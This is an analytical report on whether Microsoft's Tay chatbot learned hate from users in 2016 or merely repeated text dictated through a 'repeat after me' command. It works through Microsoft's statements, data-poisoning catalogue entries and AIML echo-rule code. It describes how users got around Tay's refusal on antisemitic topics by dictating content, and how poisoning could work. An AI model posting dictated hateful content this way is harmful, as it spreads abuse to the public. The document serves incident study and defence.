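# What Microsoft's Tay learned and what it merely repeated in 2016

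## What Tay was, and the ways a chatbot can come to say something

Tay was a chatbot, a program that holds conversations in text, which Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. The usual explanation is that Tay learned hatred from its users. Another is that users found a command that made Tay repeat whatever they typed, and that they used it to produce the worst tweets. *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (Walker, 2016) gave both explanations the day after the launch. They are different claims about how the program worked, and different evidence would support each.

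### The launch

Microsoft's Technology and Research group built Tay with the Bing team. The stated purpose was to "conduct research on conversational understanding", according to launch page text that a user copied to Product Hunt. Microsoft aimed Tay at Americans aged 18 to 24. An article on Microsoft's site describes its persona as a 19-year-old American girl, and its tagline was "A.I. fam from the internet that's got zero chill". Tay could tell jokes and stories, play "would you rather" and rate pictures that users sent in, according to Business Insider's *Microsoft just launched an artificial intelligence bot for teens*.

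Tay had a Chinese forerunner, XiaoIce. In its 25 March post apologising for Tay, Microsoft wrote that about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, and that Tay was a first attempt to find out whether such a program would do as well in a very different culture.

People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It also had profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat but did not reply to anyone there, according to Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*. The same page gives the time of Tay's first tweet, a "hello world" with an emoji, as 8:14 in the morning. Tay's last tweet, just past midnight, said it needed sleep after so many conversations, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) counts more than 96,000 tweets in between. That is about 100 a minute, too many for anyone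 to read before they went out. More than 50,000 accounts had followed Tay by 24 March, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Microsoft deleted many of the offensive tweets and kept Tay offline, apart from a brief accidental return on 30 March.

### What Microsoft disclosed about its construction

The launch page had a short passage on how Tay worked, which OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot* quoted in full. Tay's primary source was public data with the identifying details removed, which the team had "modeled, cleaned and filtered". Microsoft added "editorial", meaning material written for Tay by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The page did not specify which public data the team used or what the filtering removed. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat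 Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence*, noted on launch day that the company had not named its AI techniques. When NPR (2016) asked how Microsoft had written the algorithm, the company declined to comment, so everything outsiders have since written about how Tay worked internally is inference.

CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot* reported that Tay would keep a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status if the user volunteered them, and could use them to build a "simple profile". Users could have the profile deleted. Microsoft might keep anonymised conversations for up to a year to improve the service.

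The page also said, "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", a promise that people quoted back at Microsoft for years. The rest of the sentence said that the experience could thus become more personalised "for you". The Verge left that half out, and without it the promise sounds as if Tay would absorb whatever the public told it. A bot could keep the full promise by remembering one person's favourite food and treating everybody else exactly as before. Vanian read the page in roughly this way, reporting that Tay would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Given the year's storage, the promise could also mean that engineers would use the logs to build a better Tay later. The page neither rules out nor clearly promises a Tay that changed for everyone during the day.

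Tay's own statements about how it learned are not useful evidence. Ftrain's *Meet Tay* records an exchange in which Tay, asked what database it used, answered that talking with humans was its only way to learn. A comedian could have written that line in advance, and it contradicts Microsoft's launch page, which named public data as the main source.

### How a sentence gets into a chatbot's output

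To keep the possibilities apart, we can write a chatbot's reply as *r* = *F*(*S*, *x*, *c*, *u*). *x* is the incoming message, *c* is the recent conversation, *u* is whatever the program has stored about this particular user, and *S* is everything that all users share: the hand-written rules, the stored text, and the numerical settings of any trained model. *F* is the procedure that turns these into a reply, and it may involve chance. The example that follows uses a harmless sentence, "penguins make terrible landlords", and two users, Maya and Tom.

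The most direct way to make a chatbot say something is an echo command, an instruction such as "repeat after me" that makes it post the user's next words unchanged. According to flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the user gave Tay the instruction, Tay agreed, the user typed something, and Tay posted it under its own name. This requires no machine learning. Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) describes the same trick in ALICE, a much older chatbot with freely available code, where a single rule matches "repeat this" followed by any words and returns those words.

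That is one case of a scripted rule, a hand-written pattern paired with a response. Wilcox and Wilcox, who built a chatbot of the same general kind, report in *Suzette, the Most Human Computer* (2011) that ALICE consisted of about 120,000 such rules. The patterns are crude. One that requires at least one word on either side of "is good" will match "raw milk is good for you" but not "life is good". In the penguin case, an employee decides that any question about penguins should get the landlord line, so Maya and Tom both receive it when they ask. Tay certainly had prepared answers of some sort. New America mentions them for sensitive subjects such as the death of Eric Garner, whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold in 2014. Rules can also change while a bot is running. *Anatomy of ALICE* describes a "botmaster" who reads the conversations and writes new responses where the old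 ones fall short, so a phrase typed in by an employee can start appearing in replies to everybody.

Retrieval means answering with a stored reply that fits the incoming message. The stored replies come from the pre-launch corpus, the text that the makers collected and processed before release. Suppose that in February a stranger on Twitter asked a friend about renting from a penguin, the friend answered that penguins make terrible landlords, and Microsoft collected the exchange. In March Tom asks Tay something similar. The program matches his question to the February one and returns the friend's answer. *TayAndYou*, an essay on Smerity.com, describes a real Tay reply that looked witty until the writer found the same response in a tweet a month older. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space (2016), who claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages, called it a search engine.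 That description would fit retrieval, but the commenter's identity can't be checked.

In generation, the program composes a new sequence of words from patterns in its training text. *TayAndYou* describes an early example, Mark V. Shaney, a program that posted to the Usenet discussion boards in 1984. It chose each word according to how often that word had followed the preceding few in its source text, so "once upon a" nearly always led to "time". More recent systems use a neural network, which takes in the previous message or messages and produces words one at a time until it produces a stop marker. *TayAndYou* guesses that Tay was one of these. Such a program, trained on "cats make terrible roommates" and on many other sentences about landlords and penguins, might produce "penguins make terrible landlords" even if nobody had ever written it. It may also reproduce a training sentence almost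 word for word. An older tweet with identical wording therefore doesn't show whether a bot retrieved the sentence or generated it, though in either case the words came from the corpus.

Conversation context, the *c* in the formula, is the set of recent messages that a chatbot reads before replying. It shapes the reply but does not change the system itself. For example, Maya spends five minutes joking with Tay about penguins who own blocks of flats, then asks who should never rent out property, and gets the penguin sentence. Tom asks the same question without that conversation and gets something else. Chatbots differ greatly in how they use context. Wilcox and Wilcox report that ALICE treated nearly every message as if it were the first, whereas *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a component that tracks the state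 of the dialogue and uses it to choose how to respond. Context matters for Tay because it lets a user steer a bot's reply without dictating the wording. In this report, "unprompted tweet" means an offensive tweet whose wording the user had not dictated, even if the user's question invited it.

Per-user memory, the *u* in the formula, consists of facts or phrases that the program stores about one user and uses only in replies to that user. If Maya tells Tay at breakfast what she thinks of penguins, Tay greets her with it that evening, but Tom never sees it. The profile on Tay's launch page is an example, as is the pet name XiaoIce gives a user in one of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues published.

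The popular story about Tay depends on online learning, which means changing a system while it is in use, based on the conversations it is having, so that it later replies differently to other people. Suppose Maya tells Tay in the morning that penguins make terrible landlords. In the afternoon Tom, who has never met Maya or mentioned a penguin, asks for advice on renting a flat, and Tay repeats her sentence. For that to happen, *S* itself must have changed.

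The change can be simple. Cleverbot, another chatbot, saved what people typed to it and reused the lines when they seemed to fit. It had 45 million of them by 2011, according to Wilcox and Wilcox. Ftrain describes Tay as working in much the same way, storing pieces of input and later repeating them to other people, but gives no traced example. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, likewise wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Microsoft had designed Tay to work users' text into both personal responses and tweets. Hammond was reluctant to call this recording and reassembling of text "learning". His objection to the word is fair, but the process counts as learning under the definition used here if it changes what the bot later says to other people. It would also let anyone with a Twitter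 account attempt data poisoning, which is corrupting a system by inserting harmful examples into the data it learns from.

### What an outsider would see

Microsoft could have settled most of this from its logs. Everybody else had the public tweets, many of them soon deleted, and screenshots.

| Route | What shows in the public record | Does the shared system change? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo command | A request to repeat, then the same words from the user, just before the tweet | No |
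| Scripted rule | Identical answers to many users who raise the same subject | Only if staff edit the rules |
| Retrieval | An older tweet or other public text with the same wording | No |
| Generation | Often no exact match anywhere; familiar phrases in a new and sometimes senseless combination | No |
| Conversation context | A reply that picks up the words or assumptions of the messages above it | No |
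| Per-user memory | A phrase that comes back later to the person who supplied it, and to nobody else | No |
| Online learning | A phrase that later reaches a user who never supplied it | Yes |

Some of these signs are easy to lose. A screenshot of Tay's tweet alone leaves out the request to repeat, and flyingpenguin describes users cropping their pictures this way. Other signs are ambiguous, such as Tay sometimes giving the same reply twice, which OnMSFT's reporter noticed on launch day. That could be a scripted rule or the same stored line coming up again.

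Only the sign in the bottom row is evidence of online learning, because a program whose shared part never changed could produce all the others. A bot with an echo command will repeat Maya's sentence in the morning and again at night without changing Tom's conversations. Maya can also lead a bot on with ten minutes of penguin jokes without affecting what it says to Tom. Even a mild answer from Tay in the morning and a vile answer to the same question in the evening would not be enough evidence, since a program that picks its words partly by chance can give both with no change in *S*.

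The bottom row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Maya feeds Tay a slogan at noon and Tay sends the same slogan to Tom at three. If the slogan was already common on Twitter, it was probably in the corpus too, and Tom might have received it even if Maya had never logged on. Tay tweeted so much that such coincidences were likely. If an unchanging Tay had a one in 10,000 chance of using the slogan in any given tweet, it would have used it nine or ten times in 96,000 tweets, and some of those would have come after somebody had typed it in. The penguin sentence would be much better evidence, because hardly anybody would have written it before Maya did. Unfortunately, the people who set out to corrupt Tay mostly fed it material that was already common online.

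A convincing case would therefore need an unusual phrase that is missing from Tay's earlier tweets and from older public text, a record of someone giving Tay the phrase, and Tay's later use of it in replies to people who had not used it. Nobody else in those threads could have used the phrase either, because several people can join one Twitter conversation, and Maya's words may be part of the context for Tay's reply to Tom. Direct messages make this harder to establish, since Tom could have sent Tay the phrase in one that no outsider can see. Know Your Meme states that Tay took up abusive themes and raised them with people who had not mentioned them. This is the right kind of claim, but the site does not trace a phrase from one user to another.

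Anyone who holds a chatbot's logs can do such tracing. The blog Exploring Possibility Space reproduces a comment by a developer whose own chatbot had turned racist a day or two after going live. The developer went through the logs and found one particularly abusive person behind it. The blog's author first wrote that text users dictated to Tay became part of its vocabulary for later conversations. The author then searched for a case, with access only to public material, found none, and withdrew the claim the same day. That is some evidence that Tay did not learn this way, though the search would have missed a phrase that resurfaced in a deleted tweet or a private chat.

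## What Microsoft said had happened

Microsoft explained Tay's failure three times in two days and gave a somewhat different cause each time. Nobody outside the company had the logs, so people have since relied heavily on the exact wording of these explanations.

### From "as it learns" to "a vulnerability"

On Thursday 24 March, the day after the launch, Microsoft told Business Insider in a short statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*). This was the closest Microsoft came that week to the popular story. The statement also fitted the launch page's promise that Tay would get smarter with use. Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, had already made that promise in an interview quoted in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*.

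But the sentence is ambiguous. Microsoft could have meant that users were teaching Tay to be offensive, or only that Tay was an early version with faults, just as a learner driver makes mistakes that nobody taught them.

The company then issued a second statement, which eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016) dates to the same Thursday and TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it* printed in full. Microsoft still called Tay a machine learning project, but it now blamed the tweets on "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" rather than on learning. Microsoft did not define "commenting skills", which is not a technical term. It could cover an echo command, the captions Tay put on pictures, or simply Tay's ability to reply to people. Abusing any of these would not require a change in the system that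 all users share, but the wording does not rule one out, since users who had corrupted Tay's data would also have been abusing its ability to comment.

Peter Lee, a corporate vice president of Microsoft Research, signed the fullest account, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), on Friday 25 March. Lee wrote that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". These terms come from computer security, where a vulnerability is a particular flaw that an attacker can use and an engineer can fix. Lee wrote as if Tay had one such flaw, and said the company was working on it.

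Within two days, Microsoft's explanation had changed from Tay's learning, to users misusing a feature, to a flaw that Microsoft had overlooked. These explanations could be consistent in at least two ways. If the flaw was that users' tweets went straight into the data Tay drew on when it talked to everybody, then attackers exploited the flaw and Tay learned from them, which is data poisoning. If the flaw was the echo command, then "as it learns" was just a poor description, perhaps one that a press office sent out before the engineers understood what was happening.

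Microsoft stopped giving learning as the cause after it had more time to investigate, which fits the echo command more easily. This is weak evidence, because an attack by outsiders is a more comfortable explanation for a company than a product that picks up whatever strangers tell it. The change may have had as much to do with public relations as with engineering.

### What Lee left out

Lee did not name the vulnerability or say whether the abuse had changed what Tay later said to other people, which would distinguish online learning from other explanations. Reporters writing about Lee's post gave three different accounts. Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) said the vulnerability made Tay repeat vile statements. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, noted that Lee had not elaborated on the oversight,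 but also wrote that Tay had produced hostile tweets of its own "based on what it learned". Four days after the apology, eWeek reported that Tay had first parroted such material and ultimately generated it.

A few phrases in the post bear indirectly on the question. The one that sounds most like an admission is "AI systems feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", but it appears in a passage about future research and refers to AI systems in general. Lee also wrote that Microsoft had expected, through more interaction, "to learn more and for the AI to get better and better". Like the launch page's promise, this is consistent with either a bot that learned during the day or one that engineers improved later.

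Lee's apology for "words and images" is a smaller clue, because an echo command returns only text. The images probably came from another function that BuzzFeed News describes. When a user sent a picture, Tay would circle a face in it and post a message over it, and somebody sent a picture of Hitler. If a single vulnerability was behind both the words and the images, it must have been broader than one command, perhaps a general failure to check what users sent. Or Lee may have used "a vulnerability" as shorthand for several. The post does not give enough detail to tell which.

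Lee said Microsoft was addressing the vulnerability and would bring Tay back once it could better anticipate malicious intent. He did not mention removing material that Tay had absorbed. If abusive tweets had got into the shared data, the engineers would have had to clean the data or restore an older copy, as well as fix the vulnerability. The omission is slight evidence against online learning, but an apology of a few hundred words could easily leave out such a step.

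### The company's defence

According to Lee, the team had built a lot of filtering into Tay, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users, and stress-tested it under a variety of conditions. They invited a larger public only when they were comfortable with the results.

Microsoft also had experience with a similar product, XiaoIce. *Clippy's Back* (Bass, 2016) reports that XiaoIce had been available in China for 18 months and that its conversations averaged about 23 exchanges. BuzzFeed News added that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan and had never seen anything like the Tay episode. On this account, a comparable system had talked to millions of people without a scandal, Tay's defences covered the abuse the team had foreseen, and a small group of hostile users found a weakness the team had missed.

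One exchange in the BuzzFeed article supports this quite well. A user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, which replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. Tay had some safeguard that worked when the user raised the subject directly, so the user tried to get around it with the "repeat after me" game.

Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed that Tay had "some filters for vulgarity and the like". Business Insider's *Microsoft is deleting its AI chatbot's incredibly racist tweets* said instead that the developers had clearly included no filters on Tay's words. The employees are more believable, because the offensive tweets can't show that there were no filters. A filter that looks for swearwords will pass a sentence in favour of genocide if it contains none. Still, "some filters for vulgarity" is much less than Lee's "a lot of filtering" suggests. BuzzFeed also reported that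 Tay lacked safeguards against people determined to corrupt it, and that the "repeat after me" game taught Tay hate speech, but it does not attribute the claim about teaching to anyone at Microsoft.

The stress tests and XiaoIce's record in China are both weaker support than they first appear. Lee wrote that the stress tests were meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". A bot can pass such a test and still fail badly when somebody tries to break it, which is why critics also accused Microsoft of poor software testing. Vanian observed that XiaoIce had learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried what Tay's users tried. Microsoft had launched Tay to find out whether such a bot would do well in another culture, so XiaoIce's good behaviour in China gave little reason to expect the same on American Twitter.

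### Bryson on taking responsibility

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes about the ethics of AI, thought Microsoft should have known better because the state of the art was already better than Tay. But in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, she praised the company for owning its mistake. Others in the field were arguing that bot makers shouldn't have to take responsibility. Alex Champandard, an AI developer, had tweeted that blaming bot makers would halt progress in creative AI, and that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make.

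Bryson replied that people use Photoshop to make their own things, whereas Tay was a single finished product that Microsoft had made and encouraged many people to use. If Tay had been a kit for building bots, and 4% of its users had built abusive ones, Bryson argued, we might condemn those users, but we might also discuss regulating the kit. Bryson concluded that Tay was instead "strictly Microsoft's creation and responsibility".

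This argument holds whether Tay was echoing people or learning from them, so it can't show which happened. It also goes further than Lee, who took full responsibility "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He was admitting a failure of foresight, which leaves open whether the design itself was bad.

### What Microsoft's people have added since

Lili Cheng, who ran the laboratory that developed Tay, told Bass before the failure, "I know we will get it wrong. Tay is going to offend somebody." The team therefore expected some offence, but must have been surprised by how much there was and how it came about. Afterwards Cheng said that they had probably been "overfocused" on technical challenges, when "a lot of this is the social challenge". This seems at odds with Lee's account, because an unguarded command is a technical problem, although failing to imagine what people would do with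 it could be called a social failure. Cheng did not explain the mechanism. In a later profile for Fastco.Design, Cheng described two decades of projects at Microsoft as tending to be "social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, e-mailed the team the day after Microsoft took Tay offline, telling them to "keep pushing", according to Bass. The company then still planned to release Tay again once it was safe. On 30 March, the day Nadella opened Microsoft's Build conference for software developers, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay sent nonsensical messages to about 213,000 followers and tweeted about drug use, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft's conversational AI has come a long way since Tay*. The same day, Popular Science's *Microsoft Thinks Everyone Should Have An Army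 Of Bots* reported that Microsoft was "back to the drawing board" with Tay.

A year later Microsoft had moved on to Zo, a new chatbot based on XiaoIce. Wheelwright (2017) reported in *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots* that Xuedong Huang, a senior AI engineer at the company, told a conference that with Tay "we didn’t do a super, super good job" and that they were doing much better with Zo. Huang added that AI is about learning from data and that Microsoft had learned from what happened. His reported remarks don't specify what data Tay had learned from, or when.

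In November 2018 Cheng announced guidelines for companies that build chatbots. VentureBeat presented them as a result of Tay's failure and quoted Cheng on the lessons of Microsoft's "experiences". In the original announcement (Microsoft, 2018), Cheng listed experiences beginning with Comic Chat, a graphical chat program from 1995, and continuing to the voice assistant Cortana and to Zo, but did not mention Tay. Cheng advised companies to use classifiers that detect offensive text, build in a way to trace the cause of errors, and keep a bot that takes pizza orders away from race, religion and politics. One could guess from this advice what Tay had lacked, but the announcement does not confirm it.

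More recent interviews have dealt with management. In 2020 Natasha Crampton, the head of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, described the company's new committees and review procedures to IT Pro. *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, the resulting article, still called it unclear whether the "repeat after me" function was built in or learned. In August 2023 Sarah Bird, who leads engineering for responsible AI at Microsoft, called Tay "a very important learning experience" for the company in CTech's *Bird's eye view*, but gave no technical detail.

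### How the vulnerability became "poisoning"

Microsoft's security specialists have been much more definite. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, gives Tay as an example of a poisoning attack. According to the catalogue, Tay's later conversations were tainted because "a fraction of the past conversations" had been used to train it. This amounts to online learning, and a Microsoft website states it as fact. Tay was public so briefly that the training would have had to happen within the day for many people to see its effects.

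If Siva Kumar and colleagues knew this from inside the company, it would be the best evidence that Tay learned from its abusers, but their citation suggests that they did not. The reference numbers in their table are six lower than those in the bibliography. With that corrected, their source for Tay is Lee's post, which does not mention training on past conversations. They may have heard more from colleagues, but they don't say how large the fraction was or how the feedback worked, and they give no example of a tainted conversation.

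In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems, which became MITRE ATLAS the following year, as Law recounts. The "Tay Poisoning" entry on the catalogue's *Case Studies Page* says that Tay used its Twitter conversations as training data, and that a coordinated group of users exploited this loop until Tay generated more offensive material. The entry cites Lee's post and an article in IEEE Spectrum. It lacks the line "Reported by: Microsoft", which appears in two entries on the same page about Microsoft's attacks on its own systems. Somebody appears to have compiled the Tay entry from public articles, although Microsoft had helped to create the catalogue and could presumably have supplied the facts.

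A later version of the entry, in PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, adds that users skewed Tay's dataset through the "repeat after me" function, and that Tay then repeated the language unprompted to "innocent users". This is possible, since a bot could store dictated tweets and reuse them, as Cleverbot did with its users' lines. But the entry doesn't identify any of the innocent users or any phrase that reached them.

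Engineers in Microsoft's FastTrack for Azure programme also named the function in a blog post about machine learning security. They call Tay an early example of data poisoning, but the attack they describe uses an echo command, which doesn't require changing the training data. They refer readers to Lee's post for more information. Accounts of the incident had by then added training data, a feedback loop and innocent victims, but the Microsoft source behind them was still the apology of 25 March 2016.

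### What Microsoft has not published

As far as is publicly known in December 2026, Microsoft has never released Tay's logs, a description of its architecture or a technical post-mortem.

- The logs would show what users had typed before each offensive tweet, including the tweets that Microsoft deleted. They would also show whether an abusive phrase from one user later reached people who had never used it.
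- A description of the architecture would show whether Tay retrieved its replies or generated them, which public data it drew on, and whether new conversations could alter the shared system during the day. It would also settle whether an employee had written the "repeat after me" command.
- A post-mortem would name the vulnerability and explain why the filters missed it. It could also say whether the engineers had to remove anything from Tay's data, and which version of Tay they were testing when it got loose again on 30 March.

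## The view that Tay only repeated what users dictated

In the days after the launch, two bloggers argued that the abuse of Tay had little or nothing to do with learning. Davi Ottenheimer, who works in computer security, wrote on flyingpenguin, and Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, wrote on Exploring Possibility Space (2016). They held that users had dictated the worst tweets word for word and then passed them off as Tay's own opinions. If they are right, dictating those tweets did not corrupt Tay.

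### How users dictated a tweet

As Ottenheimer describes it, a user sent Tay the words "repeat after me", and Tay answered that it would do its best. The user then sent something offensive, which Tay repeated, and shared a screenshot of that last tweet without the earlier messages. Ottenheimer compares this to taping your own voice, playing it back and announcing that the tape recorder is alive.

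Tay's acknowledgement shows that the request and the dictated text came in separate messages. The program had to retain, from one message to the next, the instruction to copy whatever came in. In the formula *r* = *F*(*S*, *x*, *c*, *u*), the request was part of the conversation context *c*, the dictated text was *x*, and the procedure connecting them was there from the start. The copying didn't require keeping either message after Tay had posted the copy, though Microsoft may have stored both.

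The threads were public, and according to Ottenheimer, the users didn't bother to delete their side. On flyingpenguin, Ottenheimer therefore asks readers to "demand the thread" for every objectionable tweet cited. This is good advice, although a thread with no visible request is not quite conclusive, because some users may have deleted their requests.

Ottenheimer also has an explanation for why so many people believed otherwise. The users who abused Tay wanted to prove that they could teach a bot terrible things, and they sent their cropped pictures to every news outlet they could, so on this account the popular story began partly as their boast.

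### What Ottenheimer counted

Ottenheimer's main empirical claim on flyingpenguin is that the cause of Tay's objectionable tweets was "almost always dictation". He writes that he analysed "tens of thousands" of tweets, which would be a large part of the about 96,000 that Tay posted. Elsewhere in the post he makes the stronger claim that any objectionable statement began with somebody saying "repeat after me". He mentions a counterexample himself, so "almost always" is the more credible version.

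Ottenheimer gives no count, though, and doesn't say how he collected the tweets, what he treated as objectionable or how many exceptions he found. He published what he calls a "small non-random sample" of tweets and direct messages. Readers can use it to confirm that the command existed and worked as described, but not to estimate how much of the abuse it accounts for. A search for "repeat after me" would find only dictation. He may not have searched that way, but there is no way to check.

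Microsoft's deletions could have biased a count in the opposite direction. If the company removed the worst tweets first, and users had dictated most of those, anyone counting the surviving tweets would underestimate the share of Tay's tweets that users had dictated.

Even taken at face value, "almost always" allows for quite a few tweets that nobody dictated. If, for illustration, Tay posted 2,000 offensive tweets and users dictated 95% of them, the other 100 would be more than enough to fill the newspaper articles about a bot that had turned racist.

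Ottenheimer writes that The Verge went through Tay's tweets and reached the same conclusion. The Verge actually made a weaker claim, that "many of the bot's nastiest utterances" came from copying users. It added in the next sentence that some of Tay's weirder tweets had come out "unprompted". Exploring Possibility Space includes that sentence, which Ottenheimer leaves out.

### How Thomas changed his mind

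Thomas disagreed with experts who had told reporters that a bot that learns from its users will come to reflect them. He pointed out that people on the forum 4chan had been trolling Tay for nearly six hours before anyone found the command. They had got plenty of laughs, but he thought they had not poisoned Tay.

This is a fair point against the idea that rude conversation alone was enough. But comparing the hours before and after the discovery doesn't isolate the command's effect. If more people joined in as the day went on, Tay would have produced more offensive tweets anyway. A bot that learned from its users would also have got worse with time, even without the command.

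In the first version of his post, Thomas thought the echo command itself was a means of data poisoning. He wrote that the dictated text entered Tay's language system, where its words and phrases became "reusable and remixable in future discourse". Because Tay learned continuously, it would reinforce this language as trolls kept using it. A later version of the MITRE catalogue's entry on Tay describes much the same process as fact.

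Thomas updated Exploring Possibility Space at 5:25 that afternoon to withdraw his claim that Tay reused text, after he had searched for examples and found none. He doesn't say how many tweets he searched, but he had good reason to want an example because he had just published the claim.

He overlooked a conflict between his correction and a guess further down the post, that the command let developers "manually seed" Tay's language system and then see what it did with the text. If that was its purpose, dictated text did enter the system, which is the claim he had just withdrawn. That evening he added that the command possibly dated from before the full language system was working. This fits his correction much better, but he left both guesses in the post.

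Thomas made two more updates that evening about tweets nobody had dictated. Business Insider had reported that users dictated some of Tay's offensive tweets, but not all. Thomas objected that its pictures seemed to come from trolls' social media posts, not from Twitter threads, and so couldn't show that any of the tweets were undictated. Fifteen minutes later he added an example that could, Tay's reply to a question about the comedian Ricky Gervais, after recovering the thread from Google's cache.

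### Where the command came from

Neither blogger knew who had put the command into Tay, or why. Thomas guessed that it was left over from early development, when only engineers were talking to the bot. He reasoned that a system built for chat isn't normally good at carrying out orders like "repeat after me", and concluded that somebody had written the command as a separate rule. Ottenheimer similarly compared Tay to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts its makers' test cards, even though somebody will eventually leak one.

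BuzzFeed News describes the command differently, as a "call and response exercise" and one of several playful functions that trolls exploited. Chatbot makers did build such games on purpose. Six years before Tay, Steve Worswick, the creator of the chatbot Mitsuku, was giving away a set of rules for one such game. He explained in *Square Bear's AIML files* (2010) that users ask bots to repeat what they say "for some strange reason". A bot with his file, Copyme, would copy users until they said "Stop copying me" twice.

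Tay's acknowledgement, a promise to do its best, fits a game better than a test. An engineer checking that the bot can post a line of text wouldn't need that promise. But Thomas calls the command undocumented, and it isn't among the functions Business Insider described at launch, such as jokes and "would you rather". Perhaps Microsoft's writers considered it a small joke not worth announcing.

Tay may instead have learned the command from its training text, without anyone programming it. People say "repeat after me" online, and others play along, so a bot could easily have learned a reply like "I will do my best". Copying the next message exactly is much harder to learn this way. A retrieval bot can only return lines it has stored, so it couldn't repeat a sentence a user had just made up. A bot that generates replies word by word would have to reproduce arbitrary sentences exactly, including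 strange spellings. The conversational systems of 2016 were not good at that, whereas a simple rule does it perfectly.

Somebody at Microsoft probably wrote the command, and it seems slightly more likely to have been a game than a forgotten test. The command's origin matters a lot for judging what Microsoft did wrong, but it has little bearing on whether Tay learned from the people abusing it.

### Whether Tay used ALICE's rules

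A reader commented under Thomas's post that the old chatroom bots written in AIML had the same feature. Thomas followed this up, and in his next post he claimed to have a "smoking gun" showing that Microsoft had taken Tay's rules from ALICE or something like it.

AIML, short for Artificial Intelligence Markup Language, is the language of ALICE's rules. ALICE's creator, Wallace, in *The Anatomy of A.L.I.C.E*, calls each rule a category. It has a pattern, which the program compares with the user's message, and a template, which is the reply. An asterisk in the pattern stands for any words at all, and the tag `<star/>` inserts those words into the reply. A complete echo command is therefore very short:

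```
<category>
  <pattern>REPEAT THIS *</pattern>
  <template><star/></template>
</category>
```

If a user types "repeat this my train leaves at noon", the program matches the first two words, assigns the rest to the asterisk and sends it back.

Tay's exchange took two messages, so it would need a rule that depends on what the bot has just said. AIML has a tag called `<that>` for this purpose, and Wallace illustrates it with knock-knock jokes. After the bot has asked who is there, a special rule takes whatever the user types, such as "banana", and returns "Banana who?" With a promise in place of the question and no "who" at the end, the joke becomes the exchange that Ottenheimer describes:

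```
<category>
  <pattern>REPEAT AFTER ME</pattern>
  <template>I will do my best</template>
</category>
<category>
  <pattern>_</pattern>
  <that>I WILL DO MY BEST</that>
  <template><star/></template>
</category>
```

The underscore also stands for any words, but the program tries it before anything else and tries the asterisk last. With the underscore, the bot will copy a message even if it has a safe answer for that subject. A similar order of priority in Tay would explain the exchange in BuzzFeed News in which Tay declined to comment when a user tried to elicit an antisemitic remark, and the user then turned to dictation. Neither rule saves the dictated text for use with other people.

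AIML could thus have produced what Tay did, but Thomas's evidence that it did is much weaker. He found a modified copy of ALICE's rules from 2001, with entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and then tried both phrases on a public web version of ALICE. Exploring Possibility Space reports that ALICE answered "repeat this" by returning the words that followed, in quotation marks. It answered "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, with only an ellipsis. The 2001 file's entry for that phrase was a refusal, which told the user to have a conversation "and not play word games".

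Tay's echo command therefore only partly matches ALICE's. ALICE had an echo command, but a separate rule kept the key phrase, "repeat after me", from triggering it. To turn ALICE's command into Tay's, somebody at Microsoft would have had to replace that rule and add the second step, and anyone who could do that could have written the whole command from scratch in a few minutes. The command is very little evidence that Tay drew on ALICE, and the differences are slight evidence against an unmodified copy.

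Thomas could have run a better test by searching Tay's tweets for ALICE's stock replies. ALICE has thousands of them, some with very distinctive wording. When a user asks for a sonnet, for example, it answers with a line from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence about never having been able to write poetry. A handful of matches would have been strong evidence of shared rules, but Thomas doesn't report looking for any. He did ask the anonymous commenter who claimed to have worked on Tay whether it used ALICE. No answer appears under his question, only a comment that its writer removed.

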